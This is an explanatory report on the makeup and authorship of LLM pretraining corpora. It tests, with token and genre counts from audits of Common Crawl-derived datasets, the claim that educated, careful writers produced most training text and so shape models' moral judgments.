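# Who writes the text that language models are trained on

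## Training text, its authors and the claim about educated writers

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. It first learns from a pretraining corpus, a collection of web pages, books, papers, forum posts and computer code containing trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers then tune the program to act as an assistant. The educated-writer premise is the claim that educated, careful writers produced most of the text in such corpora. Some people use it to argue that a model's moral judgments should lean towards those of thoughtful people, because such people wrote most of what the model learned from.

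Most developers keep their corpora private, which makes the premise hard to check. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) sorts models by what their makers disclose. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose little more than the size of the corpus, its cutoff date and its main sources. Makers of "open-weight" models, such as Meta, publish the finished model but not its training text. A few groups publish everything, and the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, has done so more than once. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the institute, describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, built using other developers' methods as far as they were known. Any estimate of how closely open corpora resemble private ones is still partly a guess.

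### How developers make a pretraining corpus

The raw text comes from a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it reaches. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of more than 250 billion pages collected since 2007. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later Allen Institute model, gives document counts for the steps after the crawl.

The Olmo 3 team extracted the readable text from each page in 104 snapshots of the archive, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. They then applied simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages that a language detector did not classify as English. This left about 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies reduced the number to 12.8 billion, and removing near copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers,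 reduced it to 9.8 billion. Finally, the team deleted long passages that recurred across pages, mostly menus and footers, which left 9.7 billion documents, about one in 26 of the original number. None of these rules depends on who wrote a page, although the English rule excludes most of the world's writers.

A quality filter, which is a rule or classifier, then decides which of the remaining pages to keep for training. The Olmo 3 team's classifier scores a page by its resemblance to a set of example texts, which include chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from Reddit. Soldaini and colleagues dislike the term "quality" because readers may take it to mean that a text is informative or thorough. They describe the criteria that the filters actually use as "inherently ideological".

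Developers then add sources that the crawl covers badly. For Olmo 3 these were academic papers in PDF form, program code, mathematical pages and Wikipedia; Dolma also included public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Last, developers set the training mix, the proportion of text that comes from each source. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models on different mixes and used their performance to predict the best mix for the large model. Developers repeat some sources several times in the mix and include only part of others.

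These methods are still in use. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with a corpus of about 8.2 trillion tokens, lists the same filtering, removal of duplicates and mixing, along with text recovered from PDFs. It also lists synthetic text, which has no human author in the ordinary sense because a language model wrote or rewrote it for training.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

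1. Educated, careful people wrote most of the text in pretraining corpora.
2. The writing of such people leans towards reflective moral judgment, the kind a person reaches after weighing reasons and objections.
3. A model that learns to predict this writing inherits the lean.

The inheritance claim has drawn the most research. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* defends a version in which a model takes on norms and standards of evaluation from the text it learned to predict, and later tuning affects how it expresses them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise disputes the common assumption that pretraining leaves a neutral base to which later stages add values. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested the claim on models that had only been pretrained. They used an algorithm that searches, without any answers from humans, for the set of moral labels a model treats as most consistent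 with one another. It labelled moral judgments better than their pretrained and chatbot baselines did, so pretraining had left some moral competence to draw out.

It is an open question whose morality models inherit from their training text. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that gives models psychological tests, concludes that models reproduce the culturally dominant norms of their corpora, with a Western bias. A critic of the argument can therefore accept that models inherit moral judgments but deny that those judgments are reflective. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence for both sides. People can rate models' moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists, but English-centred corpora can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

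The claim that educated people's writing tends towards reflective judgment depends on an older debate in moral psychology about whether reasoning produces moral judgments or mostly follows intuitions people already have. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) summarises the debate, including the criticism that a standard test of moral development gives too much weight to reasoning. If moral judgments come mostly from intuition, schooling may change how people defend their judgments more than it changes the judgments themselves.

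This section tests the premise that educated writers produced the training text. Measuring who wrote the text can provide direct evidence for or against this premise. If it is false, the argument loses its starting point, regardless of what models inherit from the people who wrote their training text.

### Three readings of the premise

The claim that educated, careful writers produced most training text can mean different things. The majority reading is that such writers produced more than half of the tokens in the corpus. The over-representation reading is that their share of the text is larger than their share of the population, which could be true even if they wrote only a tenth of the text. The weight reading is that their text makes up most of what the model learns from, once developers have dropped some sources and repeated others.

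Graduates' share of a country's adults can differ from their share of the text used in training. Suppose a small corpus comes from a country where a quarter of adults hold a degree. Graduates wrote the textbook chapters in it, and people without degrees wrote everything else. The developers train on the chapters three times and on the rest once.

| Kind of text | Authors | Documents | Tokens in corpus | Tokens in training |
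|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | No degree | 75 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Product pages | No degree | 20 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Textbook chapters | Degree | 5 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | | 100 | 100,000 | 180,000 |

Graduates wrote 40% of the tokens, so the majority reading is false. The over-representation reading is true, since 40% is well above a quarter. The weight reading is also true, because the chapters supply two thirds of the tokens in training. Graduates wrote only 5% of the documents, however, so by that count they look badly under-represented. A claim of over-representation means little unless its author names the comparison group, which might be adults in one country, all speakers of English or everyone alive. In a country where half of adults hold degrees, the same 40% of tokens would under-represent graduates.

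Barolo notes that patterns over-represented in training data become over-represented in a model's output. If so, the weight reading comes closest to what the moral argument requires for inheritance, since it concerns the text that reaches the model. Over-representation alone could support the more modest conclusion that a model's judgments are somewhat more reflective than an average person's, but not the stronger one that reflective people's judgments dominate.

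Tokens are also a better unit than documents for this purpose, because a model learns by predicting one token after another and a long document gives it more to predict. The choice of unit makes a large difference in real corpora. The average Reddit post in Dolma has about 240 tokens, even after Soldaini and colleagues removed the shortest ones, while the average Project Gutenberg book has about 107,000. Reddit accounts for roughly 9% of Dolma's documents but 3% of its tokens. In the Olmo 3 mix, academic PDFs make up about 2% of the documents and nearly 14% of the tokens. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten large corpora for *What's In My Big Data?* and found that the longest document in two of them was an entire encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences. At 28 million tokens, it holds as much text as more than 100,000 of Dolma's Reddit posts, but a count of documents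 gives it the same weight as one post.

### Educated writers and careful writing

The premise joins "educated", which describes an author's schooling, with "careful", which describes the text or the work of editing it, checking its facts or reasoning through its claims. A lawyer can post an insult in a comment thread, and a mechanic who left school at sixteen can write an exact repair guide after testing every step.

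The invented corpus shows how confusing schooling with care can mislead. Suppose marketing staff with degrees wrote the product pages. Graduates' share of the tokens then rises from 40% to 70%, and the majority reading becomes true as a claim about schooling. But if only the textbook chapters had an editor, the share of careful text is still 40%. The moral argument depends on care at least as much as on schooling, because the lean towards reflective judgment is supposed to come from weighing reasons, and sales pages contain little of that, whoever wrote them.

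People can also write carefully about subjects that have nothing to do with morals. A chemistry paper, for example, may go through several rounds of checking and contain no moral judgment.

### Four ways of auditing authorship

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, point out that web crawls lack consistent information about authors. Researchers therefore work from indirect signs.

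The easiest evidence of authorship to obtain is the source label, the name that developers give to each part of a corpus when they assemble it. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the corpus of Meta's first LLaMA model from seven named sources and counted the tokens in each. Labels are informative for narrow sources, such as a collection of research papers, where most of the authors are researchers. But Common Crawl, a web archive, and C4, a cleaned extract from it, together make up about 87% of the tokens in that corpus, and neither label indicates who wrote a page. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses even coarser labels, dividing 10.6 trillion tokens into web and general knowledge, source code, and mathematical content.

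Researchers can divide that block by web address. Elazar and colleagues counted the documents and tokens that each internet domain supplied. An address identifies a page's publisher, which is good evidence of who wrote the page when the publisher employs its writers, but poor evidence when a newspaper's site carries readers' comments beside its reporters' articles or a platform hosts text by millions of strangers. There are also far too many addresses to look up. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) found 18,500 domains with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million domains with fewer, in a sample of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. An auditor who studies only the famous sites therefore covers a small and unusual part of the web. Some corpora do not keep the addresses, so Elazar and colleagues could run this count on only five of their ten.

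Genre classifiers use the page itself to classify what kind of text it is, such as a news article, a product page or a forum thread. Researchers also call genre "register" or "format". Wettig and colleagues defined 24 genres and had a large language model label sample pages. They then trained a much smaller program to reproduce its labels, since running the large model over a whole corpus would cost too much. The small program gave the same label as the large one on 91.8% of pages, and on 80.5% in the genre where it did worst. Those figures exclude the fifth of pages on which the large model had low confidence, and they measure only agreement between the two programs, without any human judgments.

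This method can cover every page in a corpus, so it is the best available for estimating shares. How much it reveals about authors depends on its definitions. It defines a news article as written by journalists, "nonfiction writing" as written by journalists and other professional writers, and a "knowledge article" as neutral in style and either published on a moderated platform or taken from a reputable source. These definitions suggest an occupation or some editing, but none of the 24 includes schooling. To infer education from genre, an auditor needs outside evidence, such as a survey of the people who edit an encyclopedia. The classifier also uses only a page's text and web address, so it may well count a page that imitates the style of a news report as one.

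The remaining method is to read what authors have written about themselves. Lucy and colleagues searched Common Crawl for websites with an "about" page and paired each one with another page from the same site, which gave them 10.3 million websites. One program separated individuals from organisations. Another searched the individuals' pages for phrases in which people name their own roles, such as "I am a designer", and found at least one role on 77.7% of those pages. The researchers matched the roles to a standard list of occupations where they could.

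This method gets closer to actual people than any other in the group, but it has gaps. It covers only English pages from sites whose owners chose to describe themselves, and those owners may differ from the ones who did not. Lucy and colleagues classed about three quarters of the sites as belonging to organisations, whose "about" pages seldom identify the person who wrote the text. An occupation is some guide to schooling, though a better one for "professor" than for "artist" or "entrepreneur". The person on the "about" page may also not have written the rest of the site, which can include guest posts, readers' comments or agency copy.

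## Three views of who writes the training text

People tend to hold one of three views on the educated-writer premise. The educated-writer view is that educated people wrote most of what models learn from. The ordinary-web view is that the premise is false because most of the text is blogs, sales copy, comments and machine output. The narrow-group view is that the writers are educated but come from a small, privileged part of humanity, and that the text leans towards their class and culture more than towards reflection.

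### The educated-writer view

The parts of this view are easy to find in print, but a full argument from the writers' schooling to the models' morals is hard to find. The closest is a newspaper-style column by Hanania (2026), who writes that AI learns from practically everything people have written, with "a tilt toward sources deemed credible by elites". He contrasts this with social media, where anyone can find an audience and sensational accounts grow largest. He offers no count of the text, and he writes about political facts rather than morals. He also gives other explanations for the good sense he sees in models, including their ability to reason and customers' demand for accurate answers.

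Other writers make claims about what models produce, and these are easy to mistake for claims about who wrote the training text. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who argues that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Experts' opinions could reach a model's answers through the training text or through later tuning. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, describes users of the social network X asking its chatbot, Grok, about a shooting by an immigration agent. The answers angered many admirers of Elon Musk, whose company built Grok. Matthews thinks that chatbots from different companies agree on such matters because developers pretrain them in the same way on very similar corpora. He finds that Grok comments "like a basically reasonable, intelligent person", but he doesn't say who wrote the text it was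 trained on.

A better case for the view starts from how people produce text and how developers choose it. Writing an essay or a manual takes hours of free time, some practice and the confidence that strangers will want to read it, and schooling makes people more likely to have all three. A few prolific people also write far more than everyone else. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that a relatively small number of people wrote most of Wikipedia. One person who publishes ten thousand words contributes about as many tokens as a thousand people who publish ten words each.

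Developers also add certain sources on purpose. Gururangan and colleagues found that developers repeatedly chose Wikipedia, collections of books and popular online articles. To train GPT-2, an early model, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In an open copy of this collection, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the 311,000 internet domains supplied 75% of the documents. Nine of the ten largest domains belong to news outlets, such as the BBC and *The New York Times*, which employ editors and enforce style guides, but those nine supply only about a tenth of the documents. Blogging platforms and sports sites are also among the most common sources.

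Quality filters can then make the rest of the corpus more like these sources in style. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell books, Wikipedia and the Reddit-linked pages apart from random pages in Common Crawl. Crawled pages that resemble professional prose score well on such a filter. Developers also have a practical reason to keep favoring such pages. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that models learn "a lot better and faster from educational content", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

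These reasons make the over-representation reading of the premise likely. They also somewhat support the weight reading, since developers who value educational text can repeat it. But they don't show that educated people wrote more than half of the tokens. A strong preference for newspapers and textbooks could raise their share from 2% to 20%, and most of the corpus would still be other kinds of writing.

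### The ordinary-web view

Karpathy is also the best-known witness against the premise. In the passage Willison quotes, Karpathy calls the average webpage "so random and terrible" that he doesn't understand how earlier models learned anything. He went further in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that people picture *The Wall Street Journal* when they think about the internet, but that a random internet document in a leading lab's pretraining dataset is "total garbage", full of stock tickers, symbols and slop. He called articles like the *Journal*'s "extremely rare". Few people outside the large AI companies have seen their datasets, so his description deserves some weight even though he gave no figures.

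Crawled web pages supply most of the tokens in general corpora, and they made up about 87% of the reconstructed LLaMA corpus, so the average page largely determines the character of the whole. Gururangan and colleagues, whose own concern is privilege, describe much of the raw web as repeated boilerplate such as privacy policies, along with computer code, pornography and hate speech. Adding an entire encyclopedia to such a crawl does not change its overall make-up very much.

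Karpathy's remarks are about random documents, though, and counting tokens could give a different result. Suppose a corpus has nine junk pages of 200 tokens for every essay of 3,000 tokens. A random document will be junk nine times out of ten, but the essays hold more than 60% of the tokens. Real junk pages may be longer and real essays rarer, so the example shows only that Karpathy could be right about documents while the majority reading is true of tokens.

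He was also talking about how useful the text is for training, not who wrote it. He complains that developers must build very large models to absorb all this material, and that most of a model's capacity then goes to memory instead of thinking. A page written by someone with a degree can still be useless for his purposes, and a table of stock prices may have no author at all, since a program can generate it from a database.

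Whether junk text affects a model's morals depends on what the text contains. A page of ticker symbols has no moral judgments for a model to learn. Karpathy told Patel that at scale "the noise washes away" and some of the signal remains. If most bad text is noise like this, a model's moral leanings could come mainly from the smaller part of the corpus where people discuss right and wrong, and educated writers might dominate that part.

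This reply doesn't work for comments and forum posts, which contain plenty of moral judgments. An essay from the Cosmos Institute gives the example of a Reddit post that calls taxes dumb. One such post contains no moral philosophy, but a model learns from millions of them what people tend to condemn and how others respond. The essay's author accepts that what a model inherits depends on the mix of text in its corpus, and expects models to inherit "all of us" rather than only the best. Karpathy's word "garbage" covers both careless and meaningless text, but careless text is therefore the bigger problem for the moral argument.

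The ordinary-web view could also become less accurate. Karpathy was describing the datasets of 2025, and he expects later ones to be much better, partly because developers can use capable models to pick out the useful material.

### The narrow-group view

Gururangan and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, focusing on the same sources that encourage the educated-writer view. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but they review research showing that its editors are disproportionately male and less likely to live in rural areas, and that an Anglo-American perspective dominates the English edition. The ten people its articles mention most often are seven US presidents, two major figures in Christianity and Queen Victoria.

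The pattern continues in books and news. Books3 is a collection of copyrighted e-books that apparently came from a file-sharing network. In a preliminary look, Gururangan and colleagues found that its most common authors were American and British, especially writers of romance, mystery and children's books. In the United States, racial minorities made up 37% of the population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. The median salary for American reporters and news analysts was about $36,000 in 2020, which the researchers suggest keeps out people who cannot afford to work for so little.

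The researchers conclude that people from "relatively powerful social positions" write a disproportionate amount of the text in these core sources. By this they mean men, white people, richer people and people with an American or Western European outlook. Women, people from rural areas and marginalised groups write less of it, and so have less influence on the models. The researchers also object to treating formal prose as the standard of good writing, because informal language is essential to many people's lives and, in their view, no lower in quality.

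The review is limited evidence about a whole corpus because it covers sources that developers add or use as models for their filters, while most tokens come from ordinary crawled pages. Its newsroom figures count employees, who may write very different amounts. The findings on books also somewhat weaken the educated-writer view, since a large collection of books can contain a lot of popular fiction and may not resemble a university library.

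Writers can be a narrow group even among people with the same schooling. *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right*, an essay in the finance newsletter Capital Gains, gives the hypothetical example of a college senior with a gift for understanding taxes. The student could become a tax lawyer or a journalist who writes about how rich people avoid tax. Someone with a conservative temperament, who wants to support a family, has reason to choose law for the higher salary. The journalist publishes far more text, so the corpus contains more of the journalist's outlook.

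The essay adds that political change takes more words to defend than the status quo. People who want a city-run grocery store have to explain how it would work, while people happy with the existing shops needn't explain anything until someone proposes an alternative. Opponents of same-sex marriage started writing about it after its advocates did, so they often argued within the advocates' framing. If this is right, a corpus written entirely by graduates could lean towards one side for reasons unrelated to how carefully either side thinks. But the essay measures none of these effects in training text, and its examples are American.

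*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which Aliah Zewail, Mohammad Atari and colleagues asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire. The researchers compared these estimates with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The underestimates persisted when the researchers used local languages, which fits the suggestion in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that the Western skew may survive in multilingual settings.

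Dolan attributes the pattern partly to training text that comes mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. This is an assumption, since the study did not measure where the text came from. Atari also blames the way developers tune chatbots. "Educated" here describes a society, so it is weak evidence of any one author's schooling.

The skew can't be simply Western either. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that most models put more weight on care and fairness, and less on loyalty and authority, than a representative sample of Americans did. He could not tell whether training text or later tuning caused the difference. If the text caused the difference, the people who wrote it must differ from most Americans as well as from most Nigerians.

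Supporters of the narrow-group view can accept the premise that educated people wrote most of the text and still deny that a model trained on it will share the judgments of reflective people everywhere. They think the argument's weak point is the next step, from schooling to reflection. Supporters of the ordinary-web view reject the premise itself.

### Six questions on which the views part

None of these writers predicted what an audit of a corpus would find, but their positions imply different answers to six questions. In the table, "edited exposition" means news articles, nonfiction writing, knowledge articles and academic writing. A source's "effective share" is its share of the tokens that a model sees in training, counting repeats.

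| Question | Educated-writer view | Ordinary-web view | Narrow-group view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which genres fill the crawled web? | Edited exposition has a large share of the tokens | Sales pages, blogs, comments and spam have most of them | Edited exposition may be common or rare, but comes mainly from a few rich countries |
| Who writes web pages? | Mostly people with degrees or professional training | People with all levels of schooling, along with companies and programs | Mostly educated people, with a surplus of men, city dwellers and Westerners |
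| Who writes the books and papers? | Highly educated people, who supply enough text to affect the total | Scholars write too little to affect the total, and many books are light fiction | Educated people from a few countries and comfortable backgrounds |
| What do quality filters keep? | Careful and informative prose | Clean-looking text of every kind, including sales copy | Prose in the style of privileged places, whether or not it is accurate |
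| What remains after weighting and the addition of machine text? | Educated writing has a much larger effective share than its share of the crawl | Web text still dominates, and machine text displaces human authors | Repeated sources and machine text amplify the same few outlooks |
| How careful is the writing? | Much of it gives reasons and considers objections | Little of it does | It is often polished, but its authors' assumptions go unexamined |

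Researchers can help distinguish the educated-writer view from the ordinary-web view by classifying every page in a large sample by genre. A large share of edited exposition would favour the educated-writer view. A small share would weaken that view but not refute it, since graduates also write product pages and personal blogs. The majority reading would then depend on who writes those other genres.

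That requires information about individual web authors. If web writers are more often male or American than the world's adults, some of the difference may reflect who has a degree and an internet connection. Comparing web writers with other graduates is a better test of the narrow-group view, which implies that the writers are unusual even among educated people.

The three views agree that academic authors have a lot of schooling. They differ on how much text these authors supply, which countries they come from, and how far popular fiction outweighs scholarship among the books. Adding every novel by a bestselling romance writer to a corpus could add many professionally edited tokens but few that weigh a moral question at length.

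Gururangan and colleagues found that a reconstruction of the GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from richer, more educated and more urban areas. This finding is consistent with both the educated-writer view and the narrow-group view. To decide between them, researchers would have to check whether high-scoring pages are also more accurate or better reasoned.

Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* considers a model that takes a weighted average of the religious opinions in its corpus. In such a model, the final weights would directly set each source's influence, but the essay expects later tuning to outweigh the text. Karpathy told Patel that machine-written text looks fine one piece at a time but covers a tiny range of possible thoughts, and that ChatGPT seems to know only about three jokes. If developers generate a lot of such text from a few respected sources, the result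 may look educated but cover a narrow range of ideas.

Even if most of the writing is careful, the narrow-group view could still be true, because an author can answer every objection that colleagues raise and never hear one from outside their own class or country. It would therefore be useful to check whether authors address objections and, if so, whose.

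## What kinds of text the crawled web contains

Genre has the best data of any question the three views disagree on, because a program can label every page in a large sample. Wettig and colleagues used a tool they call WebOrganizer to label about 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. By their count, the four genres of edited exposition make up about 22% of the tokens, while personal blogs alone make up 23%.

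### How WebOrganizer labels a page

The researchers started with 1.64 trillion tokens of raw text. They used rules to remove noisy pages and then deleted duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens, about 12% of the original. They then counted the genres in the remaining text. The resulting shares are "unfiltered" only in the sense that no quality classifier had been used to select the text, and a random page from the raw crawl would probably look worse. The sample includes Wikipedia and similar sites, which some developers take out of the crawl and add back separately.

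The researchers designed the list of genres by studying existing web directories and asking Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, to sort sample pages. They revised the definitions where the results were unclear. For instance, they merged comment sections and discussion forums into one genre because the model often couldn't distinguish them.

For each page, the large model received the web address, up to 50,000 characters of text, the 24 genre definitions in random order and five worked examples of difficult cases. It had to pick the one genre that fitted best, so a short news report followed by two hundred readers' comments counts entirely as news or entirely as comments. The small program that labelled the full sample learned first from a million pages labelled by a cheaper model, then from 80,000 labelled by the large one.

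Some of the 8% disagreement between the two programs comes from the large model's own inconsistency. When the researchers changed the random order of the genres and examples, the model repeated its answer on only 97% of the pages where it had been confident.

### The shares of the 24 genres

The table gives the share of tokens in each genre. The four groups are not part of WebOrganizer, and the shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

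| Group | Genres, with their percentage of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Edited exposition | News articles 9.0; nonfiction writing 6.6; knowledge articles 3.6; academic writing 2.7 | 21.9 |
| Organisations' and sales pages | Product pages 11.5; content listings 7.9; organisations' news 3.4; spam and ads 2.2; organisations' "about" pages 1.7; customer support 0.8 | 27.5 |
| Individuals' informal writing | Personal blogs 22.9; comment sections 8.3; user reviews 1.9; personal "about" pages 1.1; question-and-answer forums 0.8 | 35.0 |
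| Other | Tutorials 3.6; listicles 3.1; audio transcripts 2.5; structured data 2.1; creative writing 1.9; truncated pages 0.9; legal notices 0.6; documentation 0.6; FAQs 0.4 | 15.7 |

Organisations' pages and sales pages therefore contain more text than edited exposition does. Not all of this text is advertising, since WebOrganizer's definition of a product page includes a university's course description, and organisations' news includes announcements from government agencies and charities. Content listings, such as catalogues, search results and lists of headlines, help people navigate a site and contain little connected prose, whoever runs the site.

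Edited exposition is also a mixed group. Nonfiction writing covers editorials, essays, obituaries and memoirs, which often contain moral judgments. Knowledge articles are neutral in style, so they should contain few judgments of their own, although they may report other people's. The model also has to classify their source as reputable or not using only the page's text and address.

Even allowing for labelling errors, edited exposition is unlikely to make up most of the text. Suppose the small program is wrong on 8% of the pages where the large model was confident, and on half of the remaining fifth. About 17% of all pages would then have the wrong label. If all of those pages were edited exposition of average length, the group's share would rise from 22% to 39%. But many of the errors would cancel out, since the program would also label some blogs and company pages as news.

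Essential AI has since applied WebOrganizer's genres to a corpus with 120 times as many tokens, which could help to check the shares. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes this corpus, which holds 23.6 billion documents. A page can have a second genre label when two fit. The company also labelled pages by subject and found that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl.

### How the total changes with the definition of careful writing

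A defender of the educated-writer view could object that edited exposition is too narrow a group, because software manuals, some blogs and good tutorials also take care to write. The next table shows how the total grows as the definition widens.

| Genres counted as careful writing | Percentage of tokens |
|---|---|
| Edited exposition | 21.9 |
| Edited exposition and tutorials | 25.5 |
| The same, with documentation, audio transcripts and creative writing | 30.5 |
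| Edited exposition and all personal blogs | 44.8 |
| Edited exposition, all personal blogs and tutorials | 48.4 |
| All of the genres above | 53.4 |

Tutorials make little difference to the total. They also give little support to the moral argument, because they are things like recipes, repair instructions and online lessons. Audio transcripts range from court hearings and lectures to films, so counting all of them as careful is generous.

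Whether most web text is carefully written depends mainly on personal blogs. If every tutorial, manual, transcript and story counts as careful, about 85% of the text in personal blogs must also count for careful writing to reach half of the total. WebOrganizer defines a personal blog as the work of an individual who typically relates personal experiences and opinions. Some bloggers are scholars who revise each post several times, but the definition doesn't require an editor or a second draft.

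Defenders of the view could also point out that only some of the web is about subjects that involve moral judgment. Wettig and colleagues sorted the same pages by topic, and the largest topics were entertainment (8.1%), politics (7.9%), finance and business (7.5%) and sports and fitness (7.3%). Philosophy falls under literature, along with linguistics and literary criticism, in a category that makes up 4.9%. Politics, religion, social life, literature, and crime and law together account for 25.5% of the tokens.

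It isn't clear that this narrower pool contains a larger share of edited exposition. The researchers found that topic and genre were nearly independent across the corpus. If they were fully independent, edited exposition on those five topics would make up between 5% and 6% of all tokens, and other genres would supply almost four fifths of the text on those topics. The true share of edited exposition is probably somewhat higher, since journalists write a lot about politics and crime.

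### A second count with different labels

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) counts the tokens in each genre of another corpus, the English part of HPLT v2. A group of mostly European universities built HPLT v2 from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that also saves web pages. The paper's classifier uses nine main genres, which differ from WebOrganizer's.

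| Genre | Typical contents | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Discussion forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Text translated by a program | 306 |
| How-to and instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
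| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

The counts can't be converted directly into shares, because a page gets every label that the classifier scores above 0.4 and can therefore have several labels or none. The subclass "description" also has more tokens (781 billion) than its parent class, informational description (695 billion). This may be because the parent's count leaves out pages with a second main label and the subclass's count includes them.

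With that caution, the nine counts add up to about 2,850 billion tokens. News, a subclass of narrative, has 404 billion, slightly fewer than advertising and commercial sites. In WebOrganizer, product pages also rank ahead of news articles. Counting all informational description and all news as edited exposition gives about 39% of the nine-genre total. That is almost certainly too high, because informational description covers any page that describes a thing or a person, including a business's page about itself.

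*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of each kind of text in the corpus. Informational description accounts for 27.1% of the English data, narrative for 18.1% and advertising for 10.8%. Pages with several labels are counted separately and make up 23.6%. A further 2.5% has no label.

Their figure for machine translation is 3.3%, while Myntti and colleagues' count is more than a tenth of the nine-genre total. The two groups treat mixed pages differently, and Myntti and colleagues chose a less thoroughly cleaned version of the corpus so that cleaning would not distort the genres. Translated pages may also be longer than average. Machine translation is common enough to matter on either count, and it makes authorship harder to trace.

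One advantage of the HPLT classifier over WebOrganizer is that it learned from pages that people had labelled. It scored 77% on a standard measure that penalises both missing and incorrect labels. But the HPLT corpus is a poor guide to how much discussion the web contains, because Burchell and colleagues set their text-extraction software to leave out readers' comments. Most of their source pages also date from 2012 to 2022, so the corpus can't show how the web has changed since then.

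Burchell and colleagues also read some of the text, which is rare in work on corpora of this size. For each of 22 languages, they looked at random documents from older and newer crawls, after cleaning. They judged about 10% of the documents unnatural on average, and up to 30% in some languages. The rate in newer Common Crawl pages was about half that in the other groups, perhaps because Common Crawl changed how it chooses which sites to visit in 2017. This is some evidence for the ordinary-web view, though the picture is much milder than Karpathy's.

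These shares may not apply to languages other than English. Burchell and colleagues found that corpora in smaller languages tend to contain more Wikipedia and religious text, so models may learn those languages from an unusual mix of text. The amount of Wikipedia also depends on how developers remove duplicates. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes the next version of the corpus, reports that the number of Wikipedia documents generally fell once the team looked for duplicates across all the crawls together.

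### Which websites supply the text

Lists of the largest websites make the crawled web look better than counts of genres do. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists the sites that supply the most tokens to C4, a cleaned extract from Common Crawl. Google's patent search comes first and a second patent site is in the top ten, although patents contain almost no moral judgments. Wikipedia and newspapers such as *The New York Times* are also prominent. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, names blogging platforms, CNN and the scientific publisher Springer among its largest sources.

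But the largest sites are a tiny part of C4. Elazar and colleagues found that *The New York Times* supplies more pages than any other site, but less than 0.05% of the total. Google's patent search supplies the most tokens, also less than 0.05% of the total, so the 25 largest sites together supply less than 1.25% of C4's tokens.

Most of the rest comes from sites that few people have heard of. *OmniCorpus* (2024) describes a collection of web pages and their images taken from 16 million domains in Common Crawl. The average domain supplies about 137 documents, but the median domain supplies only four. Blogging platforms are the largest source, with nearly 9% of the documents. Wettig and colleagues label a much larger share, 22.9% of tokens, as personal blogs. The figures probably differ because they use different units and corpora, and because a count of platforms misses the many bloggers who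 have their own web addresses.

The results also vary between corpora made from the same archive. Elazar and colleagues found that google.com supplies more than 5% of the documents in the English part of mC4, a larger relative of C4. That is at least a hundred times the share of C4's largest site.

Researchers could learn more by comparing many crawls. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides counts of domains for 96 snapshots of Common Crawl's archive, along with the web addresses in three training corpora, including C4. An auditor can use these to compare a site's presence in the archive with its presence in a finished corpus. The amount of material to compare keeps growing, and the May 2026 crawl alone contains 2.16 billion pages.

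### An early corpus that readers chose

The idea that models learn mainly from good journalism was closer to the truth when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had upvoted. In OpenWebText, the open copy of that corpus, only about 3,100 domains supply three quarters of the documents. Gururangan and colleagues found that the BBC and *The Guardian* supply the most, with about 1.5% of the documents each, which is at least 30 times the share of any site in C4.

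Gururangan and colleagues say mainstream news makes up the overwhelming majority of OpenWebText, although the largest news sites supply only about a tenth of the documents. In *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, Sharoff (2020) classified the texts by genre and labelled 5% as news, 15% as personal writing and 42% as argument, which includes opinion columns, political blogs and forum discussions. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since Sharoff counts a columnist's article on a newspaper's site as argument.

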